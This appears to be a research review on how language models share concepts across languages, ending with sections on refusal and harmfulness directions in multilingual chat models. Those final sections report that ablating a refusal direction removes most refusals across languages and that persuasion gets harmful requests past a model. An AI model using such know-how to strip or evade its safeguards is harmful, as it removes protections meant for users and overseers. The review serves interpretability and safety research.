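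Tokenizers also differ in how finely they cut each language. Von Rad, Stenetorp and Lu (2026), in *Alignment without Transfer*, trained 39 models with 1 billion parameters on up to 30 billion tokens, either in one language or in English plus one of German, French, Arabic or Chinese. They varied only the tokenizer, which always had a vocabulary of 64,000 tokens but was built from text in 419, 20, 5 or 2 languages. A tokenizer for 419 languages has little room for German words, so it cuts them into more pieces.

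Alignment was measured as the share of sentences whose activation was closer to that of their translation than to that of any other sentence, in both directions. For English and German, it first reached 90% at layer 13 of 16 with the 419-language tokenizer and at layer 10 with the two-language one. The later layers were well aligned with either tokenizer, so a fairer tokenizer seems to make sharing begin earlier in the model more than it raises peak alignment.

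Stored facts also became more shared across languages. For each fact, the researchers disabled the 100 neurons that mattered most to it in English and measured the damage to the same fact in another language. They then divided this by the damage from disabling the neurons that mattered most in that other language. After correction for general damage to factual recall, the French ratio was 0.34 with the least fair tokenizer and 0.56 with the fairest. The Arabic ratio rose by a similar amount, from 0.10 to 0.33, but the Chinese one showed little systematic change.

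But the better alignment did not make the second language more useful to the model. Von Rad and colleagues compared the bilingual models with monolingual ones trained on the same 11 billion tokens of the language being tested. Adding English raised the prediction error in the other language by 0.2–0.7% on average, whichever tokenizer they used. The error fell slightly for French and rose for Arabic and Chinese.

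They call this a failure of transfer, but Kallini and colleagues tested a different kind. Transfer here means that English text helps a model learn French, not that a classifier or direction fitted in English works on French. All four tokenizers also left some tokens shared. And 11 billion tokens may already teach a model of this size most of what it can learn about French, in which case English would add little however well the two languages are aligned.

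### Parallel and mixed-language text

Leino and Tiedemann (2026), in *On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations*, trained four English–Finnish models with 1.4 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens. Translated sentence pairs made up 0%, 1%, 2% or 5% of the tokens, depending on the model. At the end of training, English and Finnish representations were about equally aligned in all four models. The correlation between the activations of translated sentences peaked near 0.7 in each, and 38–39% of neurons hardly distinguished the two languages.

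The models differed in two small ways. Those with parallel data had 12–23% fewer neurons strongly specific to one language, though models with 5% parallel data had no fewer than those with 2%. During the first 20,000 steps (about 40 billion tokens), models with more parallel data also wrote more coherent Finnish continuations when steered away from English. Parallel text may therefore speed up sharing without changing the final result. With only one run at each level, these differences could also be chance.

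This seems to conflict with *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026), which reports that removing all bilingual documents cut translation quality from 22.3 to 9.8 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation. Restoring only the parallel documents brought it back to 20.2. But part of the loss was a failure to use the right language. When asked to translate into German, the model trained without bilingual documents wrote German only 44% of the time, compared with 87% when they were included. A model can share concepts between languages and still fail to switch to the target language or to express the concept in it.

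Removing mixed text can also weaken alignment. *Investigating and Scaling up Code-Switching for Multilingual Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) took documents that switch between languages out of the training data of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and the model's alignment score fell from 0.66 to 0.43. Leino and Tiedemann added sentence pairs to ordinary web text, which probably still contained some mixed-language passages despite filtering. A little mixed text may be enough to align the languages, and adding more may then make no difference.

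Artificial mixing has had less consistent results. Rooryck, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Feeding BabyLMs Macaroni*, rewrote parts of a 100-million-word corpus to switch between English, Dutch and Chinese. This aligned the languages, especially those with different scripts, and the alignment persisted through later training on monolingual documents. *Introducing Code-Switched Contexts to Cognitively-Inspired Bilingual Model Training* (2026) found that a similar method improved matching between English and Dutch sentences, but apparently not between English and Chinese ones.

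### More parameters, more data and more languages

Larger models usually have more parameters and more training data, and often cover more languages. Few comparisons change only one of these.

| Comparison | Intended difference | What else differs |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOM with 560 million, 1.1 billion and 1.7 billion parameters | Parameters | The overlap expected by chance |
| Checkpoints of one model | Data | The learning rate, and sometimes the mixture of data |
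| Monolingual models with 5 and 10 MB, or 100 and 1,000 MB | Data | Nothing obvious |
| Monolingual models with 10 and 100 MB | Data | Parameters (39 million and 125 million) |
| EuroLLM-1.7B, OLMo-2 7B and Apertus 8B | Languages | Parameters, amount of data and developer |

The evidence is strongest for the effect of the amount of training data. In experiments by Zhou and colleagues, CKA rose with every increase in training text, including the two made without changing the model's size.

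Results differ on whether models with more parameters share more across languages. The smallest BLOOM model had the highest overlap for most of training, as the capacity explanation predicts, whereas Anthropic found more sharing in the larger of two Claude models. But the BLOOM measure gives smaller models more overlap by chance. Two random sets of 50 coordinates overlap by 4.9% on average when the activation has 1,024 coordinates, as in the smallest model, and by 2.4% when it has 2,048, as in the largest. Wang and colleagues also suggest that sharing grows steadily only above a certain size, because only the largest model showed no drop. But that model had only four usable checkpoints, so a drop could easily have been missed.

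In all four English–Finnish models, the number of language-specific neurons fell quickly at first and then rose until the end of training. This is another difficulty for the capacity explanation, because if models merged languages to save capacity, we would expect the number to keep falling.

None of these experiments isolates the effect of the number of languages. Körner and colleagues found that the averages worked less well in OLMo-2, which was trained on English with some accidental foreign text, than in EuroLLM or in Apertus, which covers 1,811 languages. This suggests that multilingual data helps, but it is little evidence of how many languages are best. Researchers running a controlled test would have to choose whether to hold constant the total amount of training data or the amount per language. With a fixed total of 200 billion tokens, going from 2 equally represented languages to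 20 cuts each from 100 billion tokens to 10 billion. Keeping 100 billion for each would require ten times as much training.

### When individual concepts become shared

Most of these measures compare whole sentences, whose overall similarity can rise before or after a particular concept becomes shared. The closest evidence on single concepts comes from Riemenschneider and Frank, who followed 200 concepts, such as "earthquake" and "joy", through the training of BLOOM-560M. They machine-translated Wikipedia sentences with and without each concept, then found the 500 neurons that best detected the concept in each language. By the end of training, 83 of the 500 neurons were the same in any two languages, compared with two or three expected by chance. The overlap was concentrated in the middle layers.

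They also set the 500 Spanish neurons for a concept to their typical values and had the model generate text without a prompt. With the earthquake neurons set this way, the model produced mostly Spanish text about earthquakes at step 10,000 (roughly 5 billion tokens) and mostly English text about earthquakes at step 400,000 (about 200 billion tokens). The neurons still carried the concept but no longer determined the language, and the model defaulted to the most common language in its training data.

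However, a neuron is only one coordinate, and a concept direction usually combines many. No study appears to have fitted directions for truth, harmfulness or sentiment in several languages at successive checkpoints. Studies of finished models can't show when such directions become shared. For example, *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) reports that an English negation direction can add or remove negation in four languages, but it doesn't report when in training this became possible.

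A study that compares concept directions across training would have to correct for noise, because a model that has only begun to learn a concept separates the concept's classes poorly, which makes the estimated direction less reliable. Suppose the true cosine between the English and Spanish truth directions is 0.75 throughout training, while the reliability of both estimates rises from 0.4 to 0.9. The observed cosine would rise from 0.30 to 0.68, and the direction would seem to become shared during training even though only the estimates had improved.

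## Surface differences that distort comparisons between languages

Estimation noise can make a shared direction look language-specific. Differences between the texts can also distort comparisons, because the same content may need more tokens in one language, use a different script, or contain machine translation errors. Some of these differences lower the measured similarity and others raise it.

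### Length

Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, counted tokens in 300 FLORES+ sentences with the tokenizer of Google's Gemma 3 models. The sentences averaged 26 tokens in English, 36 in Russian and 45 in Serbian written in Cyrillic. *Multilinguality of Large Language Models From a Structural Perspective* (2026) also reports longer token sequences for low-resource languages than for others.

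To compare whole sentences, researchers often average the activations of all the tokens and take the cosine between the averages. In *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant*, Mitra and Kumar (2026) show that this cosine depends on the number of tokens. They write each token's activation as

h_i = μ + e_i

where μ is common to all tokens at that layer and e_i is a random deviation with standard deviation σ on each of d coordinates. Averaging n tokens leaves μ intact, but the deviations partly cancel and their average has a squared length of only σ²d/n. The deviations of two unrelated texts are nearly perpendicular, so the dot product of the two averages is about ‖μ‖². For texts of m and n tokens, this gives

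cos ≈ 1 / √((1 + ρ/m)(1 + ρ/n)), where ρ = σ²d / ‖μ‖²

Longer texts have averages closer to μ, and therefore closer to each other. Mitra and Kumar confirmed this on random vectors with ρ ≈ 41. At that value, two unrelated texts of 26 tokens each have a cosine of 0.39, while unrelated texts of 26 and 45 tokens have a cosine of 0.45. A 26-token English sentence would therefore look closer to an unrelated Serbian sentence of 45 tokens than to an unrelated English sentence of 26 tokens.

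Text length affects the cosine most when ρ is close to the number of tokens. In a model where two random tokens have a cosine of 0.9, ρ is 0.11, so lengthening both texts from 26 to 45 tokens raises the cosine only from 0.996 to 0.998. This small increase could still matter, because all the other differences between sentences fall within the same narrow range.

The evidence from real text is weaker than the derivation. In Mistral-7B, the ratio of the two token counts explained 23% of the variation in cosine across 442 English–French sentence pairs and 33% across 428 English–German pairs. It explained less than 1% of the variation in CKA. But pairs with very different lengths may also be looser translations, which should be less similar anyway. Mitra and Kumar suggest that English looks central in some studies because it needs few tokens, but by their formula, short texts should look less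 similar to other texts.

The CKA values are also hard to interpret. Mitra and Kumar computed CKA on the tokens that appear in both sentences, sometimes as few as three, and the values averaged 0.9997. With so few tokens in 4,096 dimensions, CKA is close to 1 even for random activations, which leaves almost no variation for length to explain.

Subtracting the average activation over all texts before taking the cosine brings the cosine between unrelated texts close to 0 at any length. A difference of means already removes this average, so length distorts a concept direction only if the two classes differ in length. If harmful prompts are longer than harmless ones in every language, all the directions contain a length component and their cosines are too high. If they are longer only in English, the cosines between the English direction and the others are too low. Matching the token counts of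 the two classes within each language prevents both errors.

### Anisotropy

In *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026) measured the cosine between random pairs of activations in 21 models. At the layers with the most sharing, the average was between 0.86 and 0.99, so a cosine of 0.95 between translations may be no higher than between unrelated words. Researchers can check for this by using unrelated pairs as a baseline, as Kallini and colleagues did when they compared their shared tokens with 500 random pairs of tokens.

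Subtracting mean activations removes the common offset from a concept direction but not the few directions along which activations vary most. Suppose the concept moves activations by 1 unit in each of two languages, in perpendicular directions. If texts with and without the concept also happen to differ by 3 units along the same dominant direction in both languages, the cosine between the two fitted concept directions is 0.9, even though the languages don't share the concept's own direction. A direction for an unrelated concept, fitted on similar texts, would have a similarly high cosine between the languages, which would reveal the problem.

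Holmström and colleagues also tested how anisotropy affects four measures of sharing. They ran FLORES-200 sentences in ten languages through models from five families, with 125 million to 14 billion parameters. To see which measure predicts cross-lingual transfer, they fine-tuned each model on English data for five tasks and averaged its accuracy across the other languages.

| Measure | What it captures | Rank correlation with transfer | p-value within families |
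|---|---|---|---|
| ILO (interlingual local overlap) | How far a token's nearest neighbours come from other languages | 0.90 | 0.014 |
| ANC (average neuron-wise correlation) | How strongly each coordinate correlates across translations | 0.84 | 0.40 |
| λ (Gaussian-mixture dominance) | Share of tokens that fit another language's cluster better than their own | 0.52 | 0.056 |
| CKA | Whether sentences that are similar in one language are similar in the other | 0.14 | 0.93 |

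The measures disagree most clearly about XGLM, a model that Meta trained on 30 languages.

| Model | λ | ILO | CKA | ANC | Transfer | Dimensions holding 98% of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B (mainly English) | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.58 | 0.35 | 0.41 | 3,477 |
| XGLM-4.5B | 0.03 | 0.44 | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 1,702 |
| BLOOM-7.1B | 0.79 | 0.40 | 0.68 | 0.44 | 0.60 | 2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 2 |

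λ indicates as little sharing between languages in XGLM as in OPT, although XGLM transfers much better. This is because the first step in computing λ keeps only the directions that hold 98% of the variance. In every model with a high λ, just two directions remained at the layer where λ peaked. A classifier could not identify the language from those two directions, but it was 96–99% accurate on the discarded ones. The languages' clusters overlap because this step removed the information that distinguishes them. In XGLM, the variance is spread over many directions, so the step preserves the differences between languages and λ stays near zero.

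ILO uses the full activations. It takes 10,000 tokens from each language, so that languages with high tokenizer fertility don't dominate, and finds each token's five nearest neighbours. For each language it then computes

ILO = 2BR / (B + R)

where B is the share of tokens with at least three other languages among their neighbours, and R is the share of other languages that appear among the neighbours of any token. If R is 1, which is likely with so many tokens, XGLM's score of 0.44 means that B is about 28%.

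ILO's correlation with transfer was 0.84 after controlling for model size and was significant on all five tasks. The correlation also remained significant when Holmström and colleagues shuffled the transfer scores only among models of the same family, which tests whether ILO does more than distinguish model families. ANC passed the first two controls but not the third. Subtracting the mean activation changed ILO by only 0.003 on average, so the common offset does not explain its scores.

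The case for ILO over ANC is not conclusive, because the within-family p-value of 0.014 narrowly misses the strict threshold for four tests (0.0125), there are only five families, and all ten languages are fairly well supported. But the results count against Mitra and Kumar's advice to use CKA by default. Even if CKA is less sensitive to length, it gave almost no indication of which models transfer well. None of the four measures tests whether a particular concept direction is shared.

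### Script

Languages with different scripts usually also differ in vocabulary and grammar, which makes the effect of script hard to isolate. Serbian is useful here because its speakers write it in both Latin and Cyrillic letters, and a fixed rule converts one into the other. The conversion changes the tokens but not the wording or meaning.

Karne (2026), in *One Language, Two Scripts*, measured how much the sparse-autoencoder features active at the last token overlap between sentences, using 30 Serbian sentences and five Gemma 3 models. The measure was the overlap ratio that Anthropic used to compare translated paragraphs. It averaged 0.58 for the same sentence in Latin and Cyrillic script, 0.54 for a sentence and its paraphrase in one script, and 0.28 for unrelated sentences in different scripts. The overlap for the same sentence in both scripts rose from 0.50 in the smallest model (270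 million parameters) to 0.65 in the largest (27 billion).

Karne's later study used 300 sentences and the largest model, and varied one property at a time:

| What differs | Texts compared | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Script | Serbian in Cyrillic and in Latin letters | 0.73 |
| Wording | An English sentence and its paraphrase | 0.63 |
| Language | Serbian and Russian, both in Cyrillic | 0.50 |
| Script, wording and language | An English sentence and a Russian paraphrase | 0.39 |
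| Script, wording, language and meaning | An English sentence and an unrelated Russian one | 0.13 |

A difference in script makes two texts look less similar, but a paraphrase has a larger effect. Length is apparently not the cause, since the difference in token count between the scripts explained only 3% of the variation in overlap. Changing the language probably reduces overlap more for most pairs than for Serbian and Russian, because those two are related.

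These averages hide failures of individual features. Karne selected features that were active on both the English and Russian versions of a sentence and had a label describing content, such as "political leaders". At layer 16 of 62, these features were inactive on the Serbian version 21% of the time in either script. At layer 53, they were inactive 26% of the time in Latin script and 35% in Cyrillic, compared with 7% for English paraphrases. Selecting features that work in English and Russian exaggerates the gap with Serbian, but it treats the two Serbian scripts equally. A detector built from such features would miss more in Cyrillic, and its user couldn't tell this from the labels.

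Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues seem to contradict Karne in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026). They converted text in languages such as Hindi and Chinese into Latin letters and compared the neurons and features most specific to each language. Those for the converted text typically had an overlap below 0.3 with those for the original script, and near zero with those for English. The contrast remained in models with 8 and 9 billion parameters, which understood the converted text better.

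Both results can be true, because Verma and colleagues selected units that respond to one language, while Karne counted every active feature. A unit that responds specifically to Hindi may well be responding to its letters. Scrambling the word order hardly changed which units were specific to languages with distinctive scripts, which also suggests that these units respond more to letters and words than to grammar. Karne also points out that automatically romanised text is unusual, so romanising a text changes how natural it is as well as its script. If script mainly affects language-specific units, changing it should shift the language offset more than it rotates concept directions, but neither study fitted concept directions.

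### Translation

Automatic checks miss many translation errors. For the Serbian study, a Claude model translated English paraphrases into Serbian and Russian, and a separate program rejected any text whose similarity score was below 0.80. Native speakers then corrected 88 of the 300 Serbian sentences that had passed and 28 of the Russian ones. They judged the meaning to be wrong in 74 of the 88. Two Serbian speakers who judged the same 100 sentences disagreed about whether 23 of them needed correction, so some of the corrections reflect personal standards.

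Random translation errors shorten a concept direction without rotating it. Suppose that mistranslation turns a fraction p of the true statements false and the same fraction of the false ones true. The difference between the class means shrinks to 1 − 2p of its length, and the AUROC of an otherwise perfect probe falls to 1 − p. With p = 0.2, the direction has 60% of its proper length and the AUROC is at most 0.8. Systematic errors, such as the same wrong word for "poison" in every harmful prompt, can also rotate the direction.

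Correct translations can still distort a comparison, usually by making languages look more alike. *Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning* (2026) describes earlier work in which simple classifiers could tell translated text from native text and identify the source language. Machine translations also have less varied vocabulary and sentence structure. Ten translations of an English dataset may therefore share a style that native texts in those languages lack. If only one class is translated, the concept direction will partly measure whether a text was translated.

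Models appear to encode the style of translated text. *Want Better Synthetic Data?* (2026) derives a steering direction for text quality from pairs of texts that differ after two rounds of back-translation (translating a text into another language and back). *Mitigating Translationese Bias in Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge via Disentangled Information Bottleneck* (2026) uses linear probes to test whether a model's representations encode whether a text is machine-translated, and reports that the resulting bias in judging texts varies by language.

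*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (Oppong, Sahil and colleagues, 2026) partly tests how much style matters. Native speakers of Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili corrected machine translations of harmful prompts, then rewrote them to sound natural in their communities. In three models, the harmfulness directions from the corrected translations and the rewritten prompts had cosines of 0.95 to 0.996. The cosine between the direction from the corrected translations and the English direction was between −0.15 and 0.15 in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and language.

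The two directions agree partly because both subtract the same mean of harmless prompts. Even if the literal, rewritten and harmless means were unrelated, the cosine would be about 0.5. Values above 0.95 still indicate that the rewriting changed the direction little, so literal phrasing is unlikely to explain the low cosines with English. The test can't rule out problems in the shared harmless prompts.

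Many studies check translations by translating them back into English and scoring the similarity to the original. A low score doesn't show which of the two translations went wrong. A high score shows that a translation system can recover the meaning, but the back-translation may have corrected an error. The score is also a poor measure of whether the text sounds natural, because an idiom translated too literally often comes back as perfect English. Having native speakers check a sample is more reliable, especially if they check both classes.

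### Prompt templates

Chat models wrap each message in a template, a fixed set of markers that show who is speaking. The template's last few tokens are the same whatever the language of the request. Researchers often read directions at these tokens because they come after the whole request and just before the reply.

*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) gives a reason to expect a strong signal at the markers that open the assistant's turn. In chat models from several families, information about harmfulness was linearly separable at these markers, and the signal was much stronger there than in the tokens of the reply.

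Reading activations at these tokens could inflate the similarity between languages, because the activations also reflect what the model is about to do. If it is about to refuse both an English and a Swahili request, the two "harmfulness" directions may agree because they represent refusal, even if the model represents the content of the requests differently. The effect of the marker itself should largely cancel in a difference of means, because both classes contain it.

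This is an inference, because *Any-Depth Alignment* did not compare languages. A direct test would be to fit each language's direction twice, once at the template tokens and once at the last token of the request. If the cosine similarity between languages is much higher at the template tokens, either the template has inflated it or the model does not finish combining the request into a shared representation until those tokens. Comparing requests that the model refuses with equally harmful ones that it answers would help distinguish these explanations.

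### Unequal probe quality

A probe's transfer to other languages can be interpreted only if the probe works in the language it was trained on. This rules out four of the 17 languages as sources in Rahbar's experiment on subject–verb agreement. Chance accuracy is 0.5, and probes tested on their own language scored 0.375 in Hindi, 0.433 in Urdu, 0.493 in Turkish and 0.497 in Arabic.

The failures also looked like an effect of linguistic distance, because accuracy within a language correlated at −0.74 with that language's average distance from the others. Differences in the amount of training data do not explain this, since 16 of the 17 probes had 180 examples each and the Basque probe reached 0.755 with only 163. Some languages might still need more than 180 examples.

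The correlation between transfer and distance weakened without the four languages whose probes failed. To find out why, Rahbar looked for other sets of four languages whose removal would narrow the range of distances as much. Only three of the 2,380 possible sets did, and removing any one of them weakened the correlation by a similar amount or more. With 13 languages left, the 95% interval for the correlation ran from −0.77 to 0.18. It is therefore impossible to tell from these data how much of the decline in transfer comes from distance and how much from bad probes.

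Reporting each probe's accuracy in its own language exposes the problem. If the source probe works, transfer can be expressed as a fraction of what a native probe achieves:

(transfer accuracy − 0.5) / (native accuracy − 0.5)

When chance is 50%, an English probe with 65% accuracy in a language where the native probe has 70% achieves three-quarters of the native probe's improvement over chance. This fraction is meaningless when the native probe is near chance, as in the four languages above.

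### English and Swahili before and after the controls

Yoo and colleagues measured a cosine of 0.378 between the English and Swahili directions for the default assistant persona in Qwen3-32B. Because this value is low, distortions that lower the cosine matter most.

| Distortion | Usual effect on the cosine | English and Swahili |
|---|---|---|
| Token count | Either way | The link between resource level and alignment with English remained after controlling for tokenizer fertility |
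| Anisotropy | Raises it | Cannot explain a low value |
| Script | Lowers it | Both languages use Latin letters |
| Translated style | Raises it | Cannot easily explain a low value |
| Template tokens | Probably raises it | The directions came from averages over the tokens of the replies |
| Estimation noise | Lowers it | Correcting for it raises the cosine to 0.41 |
| Translation errors | Lowers it | Nobody checked the Swahili prompts |

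The choice of replies could also make quality unequal across languages. Yoo and colleagues kept only replies in which the model fully played the assigned role, which were 82% of replies in high-resource languages and 38% in low-resource ones. The link with resource level also held when they used all the replies. A different way of computing the directions raised the average cosine with English from 0.58 to 0.71 in low-resource languages and from 0.85 to 0.92 in high-resource ones. This narrowed the gap between the two groups from 0.27 to 0.21, so only part of the gap depends on the method.

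The main open question is whether translation errors explain the measured cosine of 0.41 between the English and Swahili directions. Suppose the true cosine is 0.91, the value measured for Spanish, and translation errors added a component to the Swahili direction that is perpendicular to the true Swahili and English directions. The measured Swahili direction would then have a cosine of 0.41 / 0.91 = 0.45 with the true one, so errors would make up about 80% of its squared length. Scattered mistakes across 30 roles and 50 questions would mostly average out. Only a consistent error, such as Swahili instructions that failed to convey that the model should play a role, could plausibly have so large an effect.

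## Refusal and harmfulness directions in well-supported languages

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) traced this behaviour in English to one direction in the activations. Adding that direction made models refuse even harmless instructions. Wang and colleagues argue that the direction is universal across languages in which the model reliably refuses harmful requests. Judging this claim first requires knowing what the direction represents, because recognising that a request is harmful is different from deciding to refuse it.

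### Recognising harm and deciding to refuse

A model normally refuses harmful requests and accepts harmless ones, so a difference of means between the two groups mixes harmfulness with refusal. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, used the model's mistakes to separate the two. At the last token of the request, activations were grouped by harmfulness, and harmful requests that the model went on to accept lay closer to other harmful requests. These same requests lay closer to accepted harmless ones at the last token of the chat template, just before the reply, where activations were grouped by the model's coming decision.

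The harmfulness and refusal directions are fitted at different tokens, but adding either one makes models refuse harmless requests. To distinguish them, Zhao and colleagues appended a question to each request, asking the model to reply "Certainly" if the request could cause harm and "No" otherwise. For harmless requests, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction mostly left it at "No".

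The change to "Certainly" is good evidence for a separate harmfulness direction, because merely pushing the model towards refusal would not produce that word. The unchanged "No" is weaker evidence because "No" is also a typical refusal word, so the refusal direction could promote it regardless of the model's judgement. In an online discussion of the paper, Zhao and colleagues accepted that the direction may produce refusal words rather than a true decision to refuse.

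A detector based on the harmfulness clusters in Qwen2 correctly classified 75% of the harmful requests that had got past Qwen2 through persuasion, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect unsafe requests. *HARC* (2026) describes a fine-tuning method that ties the harmfulness and refusal directions together.

In *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, Kompella and Mahajan (2026) tested the distinction between harmfulness and refusal across languages in Sarvam-30B, a model built for English and the major Indian languages. They paired each harmful prompt with a closely matched harmless one. In layer 11 of 19, the harmfulness directions had a mean cosine of 0.95 among five Indian languages and 0.90 between those languages and English. The refusal directions, fitted on whether the model refused, were almost perpendicular to the harmfulness directions, with cosines of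 0.04–0.15.

Harmfulness still affected refusal. When Kompella and Mahajan added the harmfulness direction throughout the reply, the model refused 65% of the harmful prompts it had previously answered, but only 4% of the harmless ones. A random direction of the same size changed about 13% of the harmful cases.

The later steps seem to be less shared. Each layer of Sarvam-30B except the first sends a token through a few of 128 subnetworks, called experts. For each language, Kompella and Mahajan identified the ten experts in each layer whose use correlated most with harmfulness. The overlap ratio between the experts for English and those for the Indian languages was 0.43 in layer 11 and 0.03 in the last layer, which is no higher than chance. This fits the three-stage hypothesis, though a correlation with harmfulness does not show that these experts produce the refusals.

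### Directions from 14 languages

Wang and colleagues' dataset, PolyRefuse, contains harmful prompts from three English test sets and harmless ones from Alpaca, a general collection of instructions. With translations, it covers 14 languages and seven writing systems. For each language, Wang and colleagues kept only the harmful prompts for which the model's reply was more likely than not to open with a word typical of refusals. They drew 128 of these and 128 harmless prompts, and computed the difference of means at each layer and each template token after the request. Among the resulting directions that changed the model's other predictions little, they chose the one with the largest effect on refusal.

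The result is mainly a refusal direction by Zhao and colleagues' distinction, because the filter keeps only harmful examples that the model would probably refuse. The activations also come from the tokens where the decision to refuse appears. Wang and colleagues likewise describe their analysis as downstream of the model's recognition of harm.

They then compared each language's direction with the differences of means in the other languages at every layer. The cosine similarities were consistently high and peaked around layer 12 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B, layers 15–19 in Qwen2.5-7B and layers 19–23 in Gemma-2-9B. They took the activations at the same template tokens in every language, which may have raised the similarities. Two-dimensional plots of the activations also show parallel arrows, but these are only illustrative and are weaker evidence than the cosines. The peaks are well before the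 last layer, so they do not conflict with the language-specific late processing in Sarvam-30B.

### Adding the direction in another language

Parallel directions need not have the same effect, so Wang and colleagues also tested whether a direction from one language causes refusals in others. They added the English, German or Thai direction while three models responded to 572 harmful prompts in each language, and a classifier judged whether each reply was a refusal. The share of prompts that the models answered fell to nearly zero in most languages with each of the three directions. The main exception was Yoruba, where the English direction lowered the share only from 58% to 28% in Gemma-2-9B.

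Gemma initially answered less than 8% of the harmful prompts in each of the other languages, so it had little room to improve. Llama-3.1-8B had more, since it initially answered 25% of them in Japanese and 29% in Korean. The effect of removing a direction also transferred between languages. Removing a direction derived from English, German, Chinese or Thai prevented most refusals in the other well-supported languages.

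These results show that the effect transfers, but they do not show that the directions are the same. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, fitted directions for 11 kinds of refusal, such as declining to help with a crime or replying that a request is incomplete. The cosines between these directions in Gemma-2-9B were typically 0.4–0.6. Yet adding any of them raised the share of harmful prompts that the model refused in one test from half to 92–100%. A German and a Thai direction could therefore have a cosine of 0.5 and still pass the test that Wang and colleagues used.

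The directions differed mainly in the style of refusal they produced. The direction for incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion, while others produced moral judgements or professional disclaimers. A count of refusals across languages would not show these differences.

The added directions also made Gemma refuse 93–100% of the harmless prompts. A drop to zero in harmful answers therefore shows that a direction can cause refusals in another language, but not that it helps the model recognise harm there. The cross-lingual results for adding a direction cover only harmful prompts.

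### Why parallel directions may not be enough

If the refusal directions are parallel, why do models refuse less often in some languages? Wang and colleagues' answer is that harmful and harmless prompts are less clearly separated outside English. They measured separation with the silhouette score. For each prompt,

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is the average distance to the other prompts in its own class and b is the average distance to the prompts in the other class. A score near 1 means compact, distant clusters, and a score near 0 means that the clusters overlap. The table gives the average silhouette and the share of harmful prompts that each model answered without any intervention.

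| Language | Llama-3.1-8B: silhouette | Answered | Qwen2.5-7B: silhouette | Answered | Gemma-2-9B: silhouette | Answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.496 | 1.9% | 0.389 | 9.6% | 0.306 | 0.4% |
| German | 0.218 | 3.5% | 0.241 | 13.5% | 0.288 | 1.4% |
| Chinese | 0.227 | 11.9% | 0.196 | 14.9% | 0.283 | 3.1% |
| Thai | 0.241 | 10.0% | 0.214 | 21.0% | 0.276 | 4.5% |
| Yoruba | 0.317 | 82.9% | 0.288 | 74.0% | 0.230 | 56.6% |

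Gemma is the only model whose five silhouettes fall in the same order as its refusal rates. In Llama, the English silhouette is 0.496, which means that an English prompt is roughly twice as far from the other class as from its own. A German prompt is only about 28% farther, yet Llama refuses almost as reliably in German as in English. Llama's second-highest silhouette is for Yoruba, in which it answers most harmful prompts.

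One reason is that the silhouette uses distances in the whole activation space, including variation in topic and wording unrelated to harm. Suppose the prompts within each class vary with a standard deviation of 1 along 50 independent directions, and the class means are 8 units apart. Then the average distance between prompts is about √100 = 10 within a class (a) and √(100 + 64) = 12.8 between classes (b), so the silhouette is 0.22, the same as the German value in Llama. Yet along the line between the means, the classes are 8 standard deviations apart, and a probe using that direction would have an AUROC of almost exactly 1.

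The silhouette can also rise while the gap between the classes shrinks. If the standard deviation in this example falls to 0.5 and the gap to 5.3, then a is 5, b is about 7.3 and the silhouette rises to 0.31, close to the Yoruba value. Wang and colleagues similarly attribute the anomaly to the harmful Yoruba prompts forming a compact but poorly separated cluster. If later layers respond to the absolute position along the refusal direction, a smaller gap would produce fewer refusals despite the higher score. A language offset that moves both classes below the model's refusal threshold also leaves the silhouette unchanged.

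The high Yoruba score does not appear in every model. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, measured a silhouette score of only 0.085 for Yoruba in the larger Qwen2.5-14B, compared with 0.356 for English. Rautenstrauch and Ohler (2025), in *Shortcomings of silhouette in single-cell integration benchmarking*, found silhouette scores unreliable for comparing combined cell datasets, which typically violate the measure's assumptions.

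A further experiment by Wang and colleagues supports their explanation better than the silhouettes do. In their plots, the harmful prompts that a model answered lay between the refused prompts and the harmless ones. Wang and colleagues shifted the activations for the answered prompts towards the refused ones, by the average difference between the two groups in the same language. In six languages and three models, this made the model refuse at least 75% of the prompts it had answered. Position relative to the refused prompts therefore matters, but harmful prompts in a language could fall short of that position either because all of the language's activations are offset or because its harmful and harmless prompts are poorly separated. Measuring the AUROC and the best threshold within each language would distinguish these two causes. Aziz and colleagues found that harmfulness could be read well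 above chance even in languages where refusal is rare.

### How universal is the direction?

Wang and colleagues claim universality only for "safety-aligned" languages, which they define as those with stable and robust refusals. In their results, they highlight languages in which a model answers more than 10% of the harmful prompts. Qwen2.5-7B exceeds that threshold in ten of the 14 languages, including German, Chinese and Thai, the three they chose as examples of safety-aligned languages.

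This makes the label vague, but it does not weaken the evidence of transfer. Directions from German, Chinese and Thai worked in Qwen anyway, and Japanese and Korean directions worked in Llama despite its weaker refusals in those languages. Yoruba was the only language whose directions transferred poorly. Llama answered 29% of the harmful prompts in Korean and 83% in Yoruba, and no language in the sample falls between the two, so the data cannot show whether transfer fades gradually or stops at some point. Ivanova points out that Yoruba is also the only clearly low-resource language of the 14, and in later tests on other such languages, transfer varied by degree.

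The poor transfer from Yoruba is also hard to reconcile with the claim that the directions are approximately parallel in every pair of languages. Ablating a Yoruba direction parallel to the English one should work equally well at the same layers. The two may be less parallel than the plots suggest, or the selection procedure may have chosen a Yoruba direction from a different layer or token. The Yoruba direction may also be noisy, because the filter keeps only harmful prompts that the model would probably refuse, and there are few of those in Yoruba.

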